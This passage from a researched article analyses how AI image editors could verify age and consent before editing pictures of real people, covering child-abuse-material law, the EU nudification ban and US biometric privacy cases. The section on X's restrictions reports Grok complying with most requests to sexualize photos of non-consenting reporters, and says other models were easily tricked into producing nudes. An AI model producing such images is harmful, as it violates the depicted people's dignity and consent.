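3. The depicted person presents an "over 18" credential and takes a live selfie.
4. The tool compares the selfie with the upload and then deletes both templates.

The company then learns that an adult who looks like the person in the picture has agreed to this edit. It doesn't receive a birthday or a copy of a passport, but it does handle a contact address. This may be the best compromise for pictures of friends.

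Without the face comparison in step 4, the uploader could send the link to an adult accomplice, so the credential removes the need for a document but not for biometric verification. If the credential's privacy protections prevent the company from telling that two proofs came from the same phone, one willing adult could vouch for a thousand pictures unnoticed whenever the face comparison is missing or weak. The company could detect this by asking for a code that stays the same on its own service, but it could then track each person from one request to the next.

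Treating everyone without a credential as a minor protects the older-looking boy, because he can't honestly obtain one. It also blocks the edit when an adult has no credential or doesn't respond to the link.

The credential also gives the holder's current age. A 27-year-old woman could present a valid one for a picture of herself at 14, and the face comparison might well succeed. But she would see the picture and the instruction before the system made the edit, so St. Clair could have refused.

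### AlgorithmWatch's proposal

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organization in Berlin and Zurich, wants the law to require tools for editing images, video and audio to obtain the consent of any real person shown, except in art and satire (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). This goes beyond the ban on non-consensual sexualized deepfakes that EU lawmakers were then preparing, because it would also cover harmless edits.

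The brief defines consent for sexualized depictions as free, informed, specific to the context and explicit. By that standard, a box ticked by the uploader is very weak evidence of consent, since the depicted person may not have heard of the edit. But Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann don't explain how a tool should contact the people in a photograph or check who answers. A company that took the duty to get consent literally would have to refuse to edit most street scenes, or at least blur the bystanders.

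For the deepfake ban, they would hold companies liable only for inadequate safeguards, since every safeguard can be bypassed. A similar limit would make a general consent duty more workable, and a company could perhaps meet the duty with a link and a selfie check for close-up portraits.

The exception for art and satire would be harder to apply. The exception is reasonable because satire often depends on editing people who would never agree to it, but a tool can't reliably recognize satire from a photograph and a short instruction. It might have to ask the uploader, who could avoid the consent check by calling the edit satire.

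## Whether the actual age would change the decision

Every way of learning someone's actual age requires something from them, such as a face template, a copy of a passport or a few minutes in front of a camera. Collecting it is worthwhile only if the person's age would change how the tool handles the edit. Often it would not, because the company allows or refuses that edit whatever the person's age.

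Child-protection laws don't always require a date of birth. Legislators wrote them partly for pictures of children whom nobody has identified, so the definitions give a lot of weight to what the picture shows.

### The American definition

US federal law defines child pornography, the statute's term, in 18 U.S.C. 2256(8). The picture has to show sexually explicit conduct, and one of three further conditions has to hold:

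- (A) the producer used a real minor engaging in that conduct
- (B) the picture is a digital image that is, or is indistinguishable from, one of a minor engaging in it
- (C) someone created, adapted or modified the picture so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in it

Edits of ordinary photographs fit most naturally under (C), because the child in a school portrait never did what the edited picture shows. Section 2256(9) defines an identifiable minor as someone viewers can recognize as an actual person by their face, likeness or another feature such as a birthmark. The person must also have been under 18 when someone made or modified the picture, or be someone "whose image as a minor was used" to make it.

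Those last words cover the childhood photograph. If someone edited a picture of a 14-year-old into an explicit one, the person pictured would count as an identifiable minor even if she was 27 at the time of the edit. A face match would return her current age, which makes no difference under this definition.

The 16-year-old boy who looks 22 also counts, but because of his date of birth rather than his appearance. He was under 18 when the uploader edited the picture.

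The 24-year-old woman who looks 16 is not an identifiable minor. An explicit edit of her recent photograph could still fall under (B) if an ordinary viewer would take it for a picture of an actual minor. The person who made it could defend himself by proving that he used no actual minor, and her date of birth would be his best evidence. That defense doesn't apply when the charge rests on (C).

A 1996 law covered any picture that "appears to be" of a minor, and the Supreme Court struck that part down in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002). One of the Court's concerns was films in which adult actors play teenagers. Congress passed the defense's present wording in 2003.

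Under section 2256(9)(B), the identifiable minor's face must be recognizable as a real person's, but a prosecutor doesn't have to prove who the minor is. A tool that receives an ordinary photograph of a real girl therefore doesn't need to identify her to settle this point.

Age could also affect what a company does after it refuses an edit. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, online providers must report apparent child pornography offenses that they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse for such reports. The section doesn't require providers to search for violations. Because the duty covers apparent violations, a company can file a report without knowing the child's birthday.

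### The European and British definitions

The EU's Directive 2011/93 defines a child as anyone under 18. Its definition of child pornography, in Article 2(c), has four parts:

- (i) material showing a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct
- (ii) depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes
- (iii) either kind of picture when it shows a person *appearing to be* a child
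- (iv) realistic images of a child in such conduct, or of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes

Part (iii) can include the 24-year-old woman, but Article 5(7) lets each member state decide whether its criminal law applies when the person who appeared to be a child was 18 or older "at the time of depiction". Her actual age could therefore decide a prosecution in a country that exempts such cases, but it would be no defense in one that doesn't.

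For an edited picture, the time of depiction could mean the day of the photograph or the day of the edit, which could be 13 years apart for a childhood photograph. The day of the photograph seems the better reading, because otherwise an abuser could avoid part (iii) by waiting for the child to grow up.

The EU is replacing this directive. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from a network of 58 hotlines for reporting child abuse material, describes a provisional agreement that the European Parliament and the Council reached in June 2026. The new rules address deepfakes, AI-generated abuse material and AI systems designed or adapted to produce it. As of December 2, the agreement still needed formal adoption, and each country would then have to write it into national law.

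Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women separately protects adults from the non-consensual sharing of intimate or manipulated material. Rigotti et al. (2025) point out in *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* that the directive explicitly extends to girls and may overlap with the rules on child abuse material. If someone shares an explicit edit of a 16-year-old girl, her age may therefore affect which offense applies more than whether there is one.

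Appearance matters most in England and Wales. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Under section 7(8), if a pseudo-photograph gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the courts treat it as showing a child for all purposes of the Act. The same applies if the predominant impression is of a child but some of the physical characteristics are an adult's, which would cover a girl's face on a woman's body.

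Proof of the young-looking adult's real age is therefore little help to someone who makes an indecent image of them. The test can bring images of adults within the Act, but it isn't written to exclude a real 16-year-old because he looks 22. It is less clear how a court would treat a pseudo-photograph of him in which he looks like an adult.

The table applies the three definitions to a sexually explicit edit.

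| Case | US, section 2256 | EU, Directive 2011/93 | England and Wales, 1978 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young-looking adult | May count if indistinguishable from a picture of a minor, but her actual age supports a defense | Counts if she appears to be a child, unless the country exempts adults | Counts if the image gives the impression of a child |
| Older-looking minor | Counts, because he is under 18 | Counts, because he is under 18 | Unclear if the image gives the impression of an adult |
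| Childhood photograph | Counts, because the maker used her image as a minor | Counts if she appears to be a child in it | Counts if the image gives the impression of a child |

Her current age doesn't determine the decision in any of the table's cells for the childhood photograph. A date of birth would be most useful for the minor who looks older, but that minor probably isn't in a face-recognition gallery.

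### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people, including realistic AI forgeries. It has separate offenses for images of adults and images of minors.

For a forgery of an adult, a prosecutor has to show that the person didn't consent to its publication, that they hadn't voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, that it isn't a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years.

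For a forgery of a minor, the prosecutor has to show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Consent is not part of the test. The maximum sentence is three years.

The older-looking minor's date of birth would therefore determine which offense a prosecutor could charge. The childhood photograph is a harder case because the offense against minors concerns an individual "who is a minor" and lacks the clause in section 2256(9) about using someone's image as a minor. A court might therefore apply the adult offense to a forgery made from a photograph of a 27-year-old taken at age 14, even though the forgery could be child pornography under the older statute.

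An image editor doesn't need to resolve this. The Act punishes publication, which happens after the tool has made the picture, and neither offense implies that the tool should have made it. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, whether the person shown is an adult or a minor.

### Refusing the edit at any age

A company could refuse to sexualize any real person who hasn't agreed, whatever their age. The argument for this is partly moral, because a fake nude wrongs the 24-year-old woman whether or not she looks 16. A tool that refuses only because she looks young would not protect her if she looked her age. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Kitson (2026) reports that Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on its recent ban, described the victims as "A schoolgirl, a colleague, a mother, a daughter".

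Other authorities have also focused on consent. The European Data Protection Board's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy* supports a statement by 61 privacy authorities about realistic AI images of identifiable people made without their knowledge or consent. The UK Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) guides police on new offenses for tools that create or share fake intimate images.

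This rule is also practical. A tool has to judge whether the upload shows a real person and whether the result would be sexual, and both are easier to see than whether someone is 17 or 19. OpenAI's 2025 classifier was far better at detecting people than at identifying them as adults.

### The EU ban

The European Union adopted a version of this rule in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two practices to the list of those prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act, and the additions have applied since December 2.

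Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Companies may not sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes such material without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Age doesn't appear in this provision.

Article 5(1)(bb) applies the same prohibition to systems that make child abuse material, using the definitions in Directive 2011/93. Consent makes no difference here. The only exception is a "without right" defense under national law, which can cover police work and authorized safety testing of AI systems.

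Providers can still sell an ordinary image editor, even though a determined user might misuse it. Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the rules in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make the forbidden material. The second is when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

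The recitals, which explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it, list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting certain uses, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If users find a way around them, the provider has to take reasonable corrective action.

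The examples mention neither face matching nor age estimation, although "content classification" could include an age estimator. The recital covers consent in more detail. A system *intended* to make intimate images should include a way to reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, in compliance with EU data protection law. The recital doesn't prescribe a method, such as a document or a live selfie. A general image editor can avoid having to collect consent by refusing to make such images.

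A person can be "identifiable" without the company knowing who they are, so the word does not necessarily require an identity check. For example, a photograph of a woman on a train shows a recognizable person, and a tool can refuse to undress her without learning her name.

Age still matters under the ban in two cases. One follows from Article 5(1b), which allows edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the nature of a sexual act. Changing the background of an adult's nude photograph is therefore allowed. But this exception applies only to point (ba). If the person in the photograph is a minor, even changing the background could count as manipulating child abuse material under point (bb). A provider would therefore have a strong reason to establish age if its tool accepts nude uploads, but not if the tool rejects them all.

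The other case is a young-looking adult who agrees to an explicit edit. Her consent satisfies point (ba), but point (bb) uses a definition from the directive that includes people who appear to be children. Point (bb) doesn't mention the option in Article 5(7) of the directive to exempt people who are actually adults, so it is uncertain whether proof that she is an adult would be enough.

The European Commission's December 2 press release, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, announced draft guidelines on how the bans apply. The draft is open for comment until January 8, 2027. Until the Commission finalizes the guidelines, companies have to rely mainly on the regulation and its recitals.

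### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount applies to most companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €1 million up to €70,000. The lower limit is less of a threat to the small apps that specialize in undressing people.

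National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans. Shortly before the bans took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The European Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of nudification apps.

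The ban mainly applies to companies. The AI Act's general definition of a "deployer" excludes purely personal use, so criminal law governs cases such as a teenager at home digitally undressing a classmate in a photograph. The regulation leaves prosecutions and national remedies in place.

Open models are another difficulty because anyone can download and modify them. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that if someone deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, the result counts as a new system and that person is responsible for it. Someone who does this is unlikely to add an age check.

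### X's restrictions and later tests

X tried a rule of this kind almost a year before the EU ban. On January 14, 2026, it announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users. It also said it would block users from generating such images of real people wherever the images are illegal. The restriction on edits applied regardless of the person's age and went further than the EU ban, which does not cover swimwear.

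Not every system applied the rule. In tests Reuters published in early February, reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualized versions. They often added that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests. Grok's public account on X had become more restrictive than the chatbot.

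Even if a tool had known the exact age of everyone in the photographs, that would not have prevented these failures, because the people were adult reporters.

Köver notes that the rival tools from OpenAI and Google block requests for nude or sexual pictures of a person, but that users can get around the blocks. The article links to an October 2026 Ars Technica story about researchers who found new models from both companies easy to trick into making nudes.

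These failures give a company a reason to judge age even for edits it refuses for everyone. Suppose users attempt 1,000 explicit edits of children and the general checks stop 96%, the share OpenAI's checks caught in one test of Images 2.0. If a separate classifier then recognizes the child in 97% of the remaining 40 uploads, the rate OpenAI's classifier achieved in 2025, about one edit gets through.

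The two figures come from different systems and tests, so the result is only an illustration. But the second check has an advantage if it looks only at the uploaded photograph, because clever wording in the instruction can't affect it. It also uses apparent age, so it doesn't need a gallery.

### Three cases and three kinds of edit

Whether actual age matters depends largely on how the company sorts its edits. The table covers a company that refuses explicit edits for everyone, refuses swimwear edits only for minors, and allows background changes for everyone. The appearance check uses a threshold of 18. Bold marks the cells where actual age could change the result.

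| Case | Explicit edit | Swimwear edit | New background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young-looking adult | Refuse | **By appearance, refuse. By actual age, allow.** | Allow |
| Older-looking minor | Refuse | **By appearance, allow. By actual age, refuse.** | Allow |
| Childhood photograph | Refuse | **By appearance or age at capture, refuse. By actual age now, allow.** | Allow |

Only the swimwear column is affected, and there the age now still gives the wrong answer for the childhood photograph.

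A threshold of 25 leaves even fewer cases in which the actual age would change the decision, because the tool would already refuse the boy without knowing his date of birth. The remaining cases are mainly the young-looking adult and other adults refused because of the safety margin, and the tool still needs a reliable capture date before it can lift those refusals.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 950 of 1,000 uploads show adults and 50 show minors, and that 10% of the requests in each group are for edits that the company refuses only when the photo shows a minor. That is 95 requests involving adults and five involving minors. If the classifier wrongly flags one adult in five, the company will refuse 19 of the requests involving adults, along with all or nearly all of those involving minors.

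Assuming, as before, that a face search produces a trustworthy age 28% of the time, searching for these 24 people would let the company restore about five edits. About five of the people it searched for would be children. A company whose rules for adults and minors differed less would restore even fewer edits.

At the other extreme, OpenAI's 2025 ban on editing pictures of children made a person's age matter even when the edit only replaced the sky. A company with such a rule has much more to gain from learning actual ages.

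The problem also has a simpler solution, which is to allow harmless edits to photos of minors. If the tool is allowed to replace the sky in a photo of a 14-year-old, it doesn't have to establish that the 24-year-old woman isn't 14 before doing the same for her. This requires the company to tell harmless instructions from harmful ones, but it has to do that anyway if it refuses some edits regardless of the person's age.

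### Swimwear, romance and cosmetic changes

Some edits are hard to place in either of the other two columns. Swimwear edits are the most important of these, because so many of the Grok requests asked for bikinis. The EU defines intimate parts to include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and it expressly excluded partly nude pictures that show none of them. The ban on non-consensual intimate images therefore doesn't usually cover a realistic bikini edit of a stranger.

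A swimwear edit of a minor will often also be outside the definitions of child abuse material, although the boundary varies. In United States v. Knox (1994), a federal appeals court held that a picture can be a "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genital area even when clothing covers it. The British term "indecent" is also broader than "sexually explicit". The pose and framing may therefore matter as much as the amount of clothing.

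Companies could follow X and refuse all swimwear edits of real people. This protects the stranger on the train as well as the schoolgirl, but it also blocks a woman who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her before buying it. The EU's recitals mention try-on applications as a lawful use. A live selfie would suit these applications better than a gallery, because the customer is usually the person depicted and can take the selfie.

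Alternatively, a company could allow swimwear edits only of adults who have agreed to them. Actual age would then matter only for people who had agreed. If a stranger uploaded someone else's photograph, the company would refuse the edit without needing to check the person's age.

Romantic edits are different because they often involve two people. A company may well allow an edit in which two adults kiss but refuse one in which an adult kisses a 16-year-old, so it needs to classify both faces correctly. If a face search produces a trustworthy age for 28% of people, it would do so for both people in a pair only about 8% of the time, assuming the two searches succeed or fail independently.

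Here, too, consent matters as well as age. A man who adds himself to a colleague's photograph as her boyfriend may embarrass or frighten her whether she is 24 or 44. If the two really are a couple, both can probably confirm that they want the picture.

The case for learning actual ages is weakest for cosmetic changes. A company might let adults slim their waists or enlarge their lips but refuse this to minors out of concern for minors' body image. A mistake in either direction usually does less harm than with a sexual edit. The uploader will often be editing a selfie, and many other apps offer the same filters. An age estimate seems good enough, and searching a database of faces before smoothing someone's skin would harm users' privacy more than the rule could help them.

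Some cosmetic edits need more care. Making a child look older can be harmless, such as adding gray hair for a joke, but an uploader could also age the face slightly and then ask for swimwear in a new upload. It is better for the company to keep the original picture's classification with the edited version, which doesn't require identifying anyone. This works as long as the uploader stays within the same tool and doesn't remove the label.

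### Consenting adults

Refusing all explicit edits mainly burdens adults who want them. A woman might want a nude portrait of herself, a performer might want to adapt pictures for lawful work, and a patient considering breast reconstruction might want to see the likely result. The EU ban doesn't require a company to refuse any of these edits if the person shown has validly consented, and its recitals specifically allow for medical uses.

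Supporters of the rule can reply that a general image editor doesn't have to offer every lawful service, and that someone who wants an intimate portrait can go to a specialist that collects proof of consent. This is reasonable for one company but less convincing if every company does the same, because the specialist may not exist or may be too expensive. Adults would then lose a lawful use because the tools can't distinguish them from people who are lying.

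A tool can serve these adults without recognizing strangers. To make an explicit edit lawfully, the company needs the depicted person's consent, and someone who can give consent can usually prove her age in the same session. A live selfie and an "over 18" credential would establish both without a database of faces. If the company can't reach her, it still lacks her consent, even if a database shows that she is 24.

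Suppose a woman of 24 who looks 16 consents to an edit of her photo. In England, even if a company confirmed her age and recorded her consent, the edited picture could still be illegal if it is indecent and gives the impression of showing a child.

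## Whether US biometric privacy laws allow the match

Swimwear edits are among the few edits where a person's date of birth could change whether the edit is allowed. To find that date by face recognition, a company has to compute a template of the person's face, and that person may never have heard of the company. Illinois and Texas both restrict this. Most of the court decisions concern the Illinois law because individuals can sue under it.

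### The Illinois statute

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, biometric identifiers are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. They do not include photographs, demographic data, or physical descriptions such as eye color. BIPA also covers biometric information, which is anything based on a biometric identifier and used to identify an individual.

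Before a private company collects either kind of data, it has to do three things:

1. Tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data.
2. Tell them in writing what the data is for and how long the company will keep it.
3. Receive a written release from them.

An electronic signature has counted as a written release since August 2024, so users can probably give their own release by pressing a button in an app.

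The company must also publish a retention policy. It must destroy the data once it has achieved its original purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. An age check takes seconds, so the company should delete the template of an uploaded face almost immediately. The rule is harder to apply to a gallery, because it is unclear when the three years start for someone who has never interacted with the company. The Act also forbids selling or otherwise profiting from biometric data, even with the person's consent. That could be a problem for a vendor that charges image companies to search its gallery.

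Anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for their actual loss if that is higher, plus legal fees. An image editor that computed templates of 100,000 people protected by the Act could owe $100 million if it was negligent and $500 million if it was reckless.

In Cothron v. White Castle (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, so ten uploads of the same woman could have led to ten awards of damages. The 2024 amendment limits her to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. This helps a company whose users repeatedly edit images of the same few people, but does little for one whose uploads mostly show different people.

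The Act's only wording relevant to children allows a "legally authorized representative" to receive the notices and sign the release. A parent would normally qualify. The Act doesn't set an age below which a representative has to sign, so it is unclear whether a 16-year-old's own signature is enough.

### Texas and Washington

The Texas law, section 503.001 of the *Business and Commerce Code*, applies to anyone who captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, and only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

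| | Illinois | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face data covered | Scan of face geometry | Record of face geometry |
| Permission | Written notice and written release | Notice and consent, in no set form |
| Deletion | When the purpose is met, or three years after the last interaction if sooner | Within a reasonable time, at most a year after the purpose expires |
| Who can sue | Any aggrieved person | The attorney general |
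| Amount per violation | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual damages if higher | Up to $25,000 |
| Exemption for AI systems | None | Yes, unless the system is for uniquely identifying a specific individual |
| Exemption for preventing illegal activity | None in general | Yes, for AI systems |

Both exemptions in the Texas column took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the same amendment, a company that copies its gallery from the web can't treat a picture's presence there as evidence, on its own, that the person in it consented to a face scan, unless that person made the picture public. A company could therefore argue that an actress who posts her own portraits has consented, but not that a schoolgirl has consented because her picture is on her school's website.

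Washington's 2017 biometric statute excludes data generated from photographs, so it hardly affects an image editor. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is more relevant, because its definition of biometric data includes images of a face from which someone could extract an identifying template. Individuals can sue under that law through the state's consumer protection act.

### Asking someone the company hasn't identified

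The main legal difficulty for a face search is the order in which things have to happen:

1. The company needs a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry.
2. Only the depicted person or their representative can sign it.
3. The depicted person is often not the uploader.
4. To ask for a signature, the company has to know who the person is and how to reach them.
5. If it has only a photograph, it would find this out by computing a template and searching for a match.
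6. Computing the template is the step that requires the release.

The company would need permission to collect a person's biometric data, but it would have to collect the data to learn whose permission to ask for. It also couldn't tell beforehand whether a parent should sign, because the tool would use the match to learn whether the person is a minor.

Recruiting volunteers for the gallery doesn't solve this problem. Even if ten million people signed releases and added their faces and birth dates, the tool would have to compute a template from each new photograph before it could check whether the person was one of them. It would therefore also scan people in those photographs who never signed.

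Step 3 of the argument doesn't apply to selfies, and step 5 doesn't apply if the uploader provides the depicted person's phone number. Step 6 holds only if a template made from a photograph is a biometric identifier, which companies have disputed in court for a decade.

### Consent through the uploader

An uploader's confirmation that everyone in a picture has agreed doesn't satisfy BIPA for the other people in it. If a man photographs a woman on a train and ticks a box saying she agreed, his tick is not a release from her. Texas doesn't require a signature, but the consent still has to come from the individual.

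The uploader could instead send the depicted person a link to sign the release. But anyone who can sign it can also prove their age, so the company no longer needs to search a gallery for their face. A mother who signs for her son can also give his date of birth, but she can't sign for the other children in a photo of his party.

Valid consent is therefore easiest to get when a face search adds the least.

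### A safety exception

BIPA exempts some health care data, many financial institutions, and contractors working for state or local government, but it has no exception for protecting children.

In Martell v. X Corp., the plaintiff had uploaded a picture of himself to X, which used a program called PhotoDNA to compute a hash, a kind of digital signature for the image. X compared the hash with those of known child exploitation images, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that represented X. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the case on June 13, 2024, because the plaintiff had not alleged that the hashes identified the people in the photos, according to Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X* (2024). The dismissal was not based on the scan's purpose, so it is not evidence that courts have created an exception for scans that look for child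 exploitation images.

Unlike PhotoDNA, which finds copies of a particular picture, a face template finds a particular person in different pictures. The ruling therefore helps a company that checks uploads against known abuse images, but it gives little support to one that uses a face to look up a girl's name and birthday, even for good reasons.

Texas's biometric law has an exception that might apply. The law doesn't cover AI systems developed or deployed to prevent or detect harassment or "any other illegal activity". A company could argue that a face search to stop abusive edits of minors fits this wording. The argument is strongest for explicit edits, but a company can refuse those without knowing the person's date of birth. It is weaker for a swimwear edit of a 17-year-old, which may be lawful even if the company's own rules forbid it.

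### Cases about people who never used the service

Several plaintiffs have sued over photographs of them that other people uploaded. In Norberg v. Shutterfly, a friend had uploaded group photos to a picture-sharing site and tagged the plaintiff, who had no account. Shutterfly argued that BIPA excludes information derived from photographs, but an Illinois federal court refused to dismiss the case in December 2015, according to the National Law Review.

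The same court gave a fuller explanation in *Rivera v. Google, Inc.* (2017). Lindabeth Rivera didn't use Google Photos, but someone who did had taken about eleven pictures of her in Illinois. Rivera alleged that Google scanned each picture as it was uploaded, created a template of her face, and used it to group her pictures and to recognize her age, gender, race and location.

Google argued that only a scan made in person could count. The court disagreed, because the definition lists kinds of measurement without specifying how a company must take them. A fingerprint can be taken with ink or digitally, and a face scan can likewise come from a photograph. Google's template, as Rivera described it, was therefore a biometric identifier.

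Alejandro Monroy brought a similar case against Shutterfly. In September 2014 a Shutterfly user in Chicago uploaded a picture of him and, when the site asked for a name, typed "Alex Monroy". In *Monroy v. Shutterfly, Inc.* (2017), the court agreed with the company that data taken from a photograph can't be "biometric information", because that definition excludes anything derived from an excluded item, but held that the data can still be a "biometric identifier".

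Monroy lived in Florida, and Shutterfly was based in California. BIPA applies only if the relevant events happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, and the court couldn't yet tell whether they had. An image company faces the same uncertainty. It can usually estimate where an uploader is, but an uploader in Indiana may well have a picture of a woman from Chicago.

All three decisions came early in the proceedings, when a court must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Rivera later lost in federal court, in *Rivera et al v. Google LLC* (2018). By then the evidence included at least 27 photos taken by a friend, who had labelled the group of pictures with Rivera's name. The court found that neither creating nor keeping the template had caused a concrete injury, which federal courts require before they can hear a case. It did not decide whether the template was a biometric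 identifier.

That ruling gives companies limited protection, because BIPA also allows suits in state court. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held in Rosenbach v. Six Flags that people can sue over a violation of their BIPA rights without showing any further harm.

### Zellmer and templates that can't identify

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature looked for faces in new photos, cropped and straightened them, and turned each into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition. Whether or not there was a match, it deleted the signature within a fraction of a second of creating it.

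The trial judge ruled for Facebook because the company could not get consent from "every stranger whose face happened to be caught on camera". The judge essentially used the six-step argument as a reason to read the Act narrowly.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, rejected that reason in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nelson, 2024). BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it covers people who aren't customers, and the court had to apply the text even if the result was harsh. Courts that follow this part of the ruling won't excuse an image-editing company for failing to get consent, even if asking was impossible.

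Facebook still won, on different grounds. The court held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, and that on the evidence, Facebook's signatures could not identify people who didn't use Facebook. A product manager had testified that nobody could reverse-engineer the signatures, and Zellmer had little evidence to the contrary.

This suggests that a company might lawfully run the match if it built a gallery only from people who have signed releases, compared each uploaded face with it, and immediately deleted the result. The people in the gallery would have consented, and everyone else's templates would match nobody. On Nelson's reasoning, the scans of everyone else might then fall outside BIPA, in which case the order of the six steps would no longer matter.

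However, the tool could find birthdays only for members. It would find the birthday of the 16-year-old boy who looks 22 only if a parent had signed him up. If the company tried to protect more minors by adding people without releases, the templates could identify those people, and the company would lose the defense.

Even the opt-in design carries legal risk. A template that fails to match in one gallery may match in another built with the same software, so a future plaintiff with a good expert witness might show that the template *can* identify a non-member. The court also left open whether making and almost immediately deleting a signature counts as collecting it. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, points out that the Ninth Circuit is not normally the leading authority on an Illinois statute. Other courts may disagree with it.

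In a more recent case, an attendee sued Northwestern University over its use of the photo-sharing platform SpotMyPhotos at events. An Illinois federal judge dismissed the claims on April 17, 2026, because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the platform collected biometric identifiers or information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). The judge allowed the plaintiff to try again with more detail, as Berg (2026) reports in *Northwestern Escapes Event-Photos Biometric Suit, For Now*.

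Matching on the uploader's phone might provide another defense. In 2024 an Illinois federal judge dismissed claims over Samsung's Gallery app. Zmick, Donoho and Maatman, in *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses Class Action Privacy Claims*, see the decision as good news for companies that supply technology but don't control or store the biometric data it generates. This defense could cover the template of the uploaded face but not the gallery it is matched against, which the company has to create before putting a copy on anyone's phone.

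### Whether age estimation escapes these laws

Zellmer is also the closest authority on age estimation. The plaintiff argued that face signatures must be identifiers because they could predict a person's age and gender. Nelson answered that age and gender don't identify anyone, even when combined.

An age estimate also seems to be demographic data, which BIPA excludes from its list of identifiers. But a model has to process the face to produce the estimate, and a plaintiff could object to the intermediate numbers it computes. The safest design is probably a model trained only to estimate age, which returns a number and keeps nothing else. A company that already runs face recognition could save computation by estimating age from its existing templates, but that would be close to what Rivera alleged, and using a template to estimate age would not make it any less of an identifier.

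Texas now exempts AI systems from its biometric privacy law unless a company uses one "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". That limit doesn't affect an age estimator, which identifies no one. A search that uses a person's face to find their date of birth would have to rely on the separate exemption for preventing illegal activity, because it identifies the person.

### Lensa and other portrait apps

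Courts could have decided how BIPA applies to image editing itself in suits over AI portrait apps, but the main suits ended on procedural grounds. The best known concerns Lensa, a Prisma Labs app that became very popular in late 2022. Its "magic avatars" feature produced stylized portraits from eight to twenty photos of a person.

Loevy & Loevy's *Flora et al v. Prisma Labs, Inc* (2023), a complaint the Chicago law firm filed for five Illinois residents, including a minor, alleges that Prisma collected users' face geometry without a proper release and used it to train its software. The complaint also raises the problem of users uploading photos of other people. Prisma's Lensa app asked users to confirm their age, but nothing stopped them from uploading pictures of an ex-partner or a school rival. One reporter uploaded childhood photographs and received nude images in return.

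The five plaintiffs had used Lensa and accepted its terms, which required disputes to go to arbitration. In August 2023 a court enforced that clause, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds That Plaintiffs Must Arbitrate Their BIPA Claims* (2023). A school rival who never installed Lensa would not have accepted the terms, so an arbitration clause protects a company better against its own users than against people who never used the app.

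In a second suit, over training data, Tyrone Brantley alleged that Prisma had taken biometric data from LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted that he believed the scraped websites included Illinois high school yearbook pictures. Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear* (2024) reports that the judge dismissed the case in August 2024 for lack of standing and of jurisdiction over Prisma. A suit against the Canadian maker of Voilà AI Artist, which turns faces into cartoons, also failed for lack of jurisdiction, according to Law Street Media's *Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Canadian Wemagine.AI Rejected for Second Time*.

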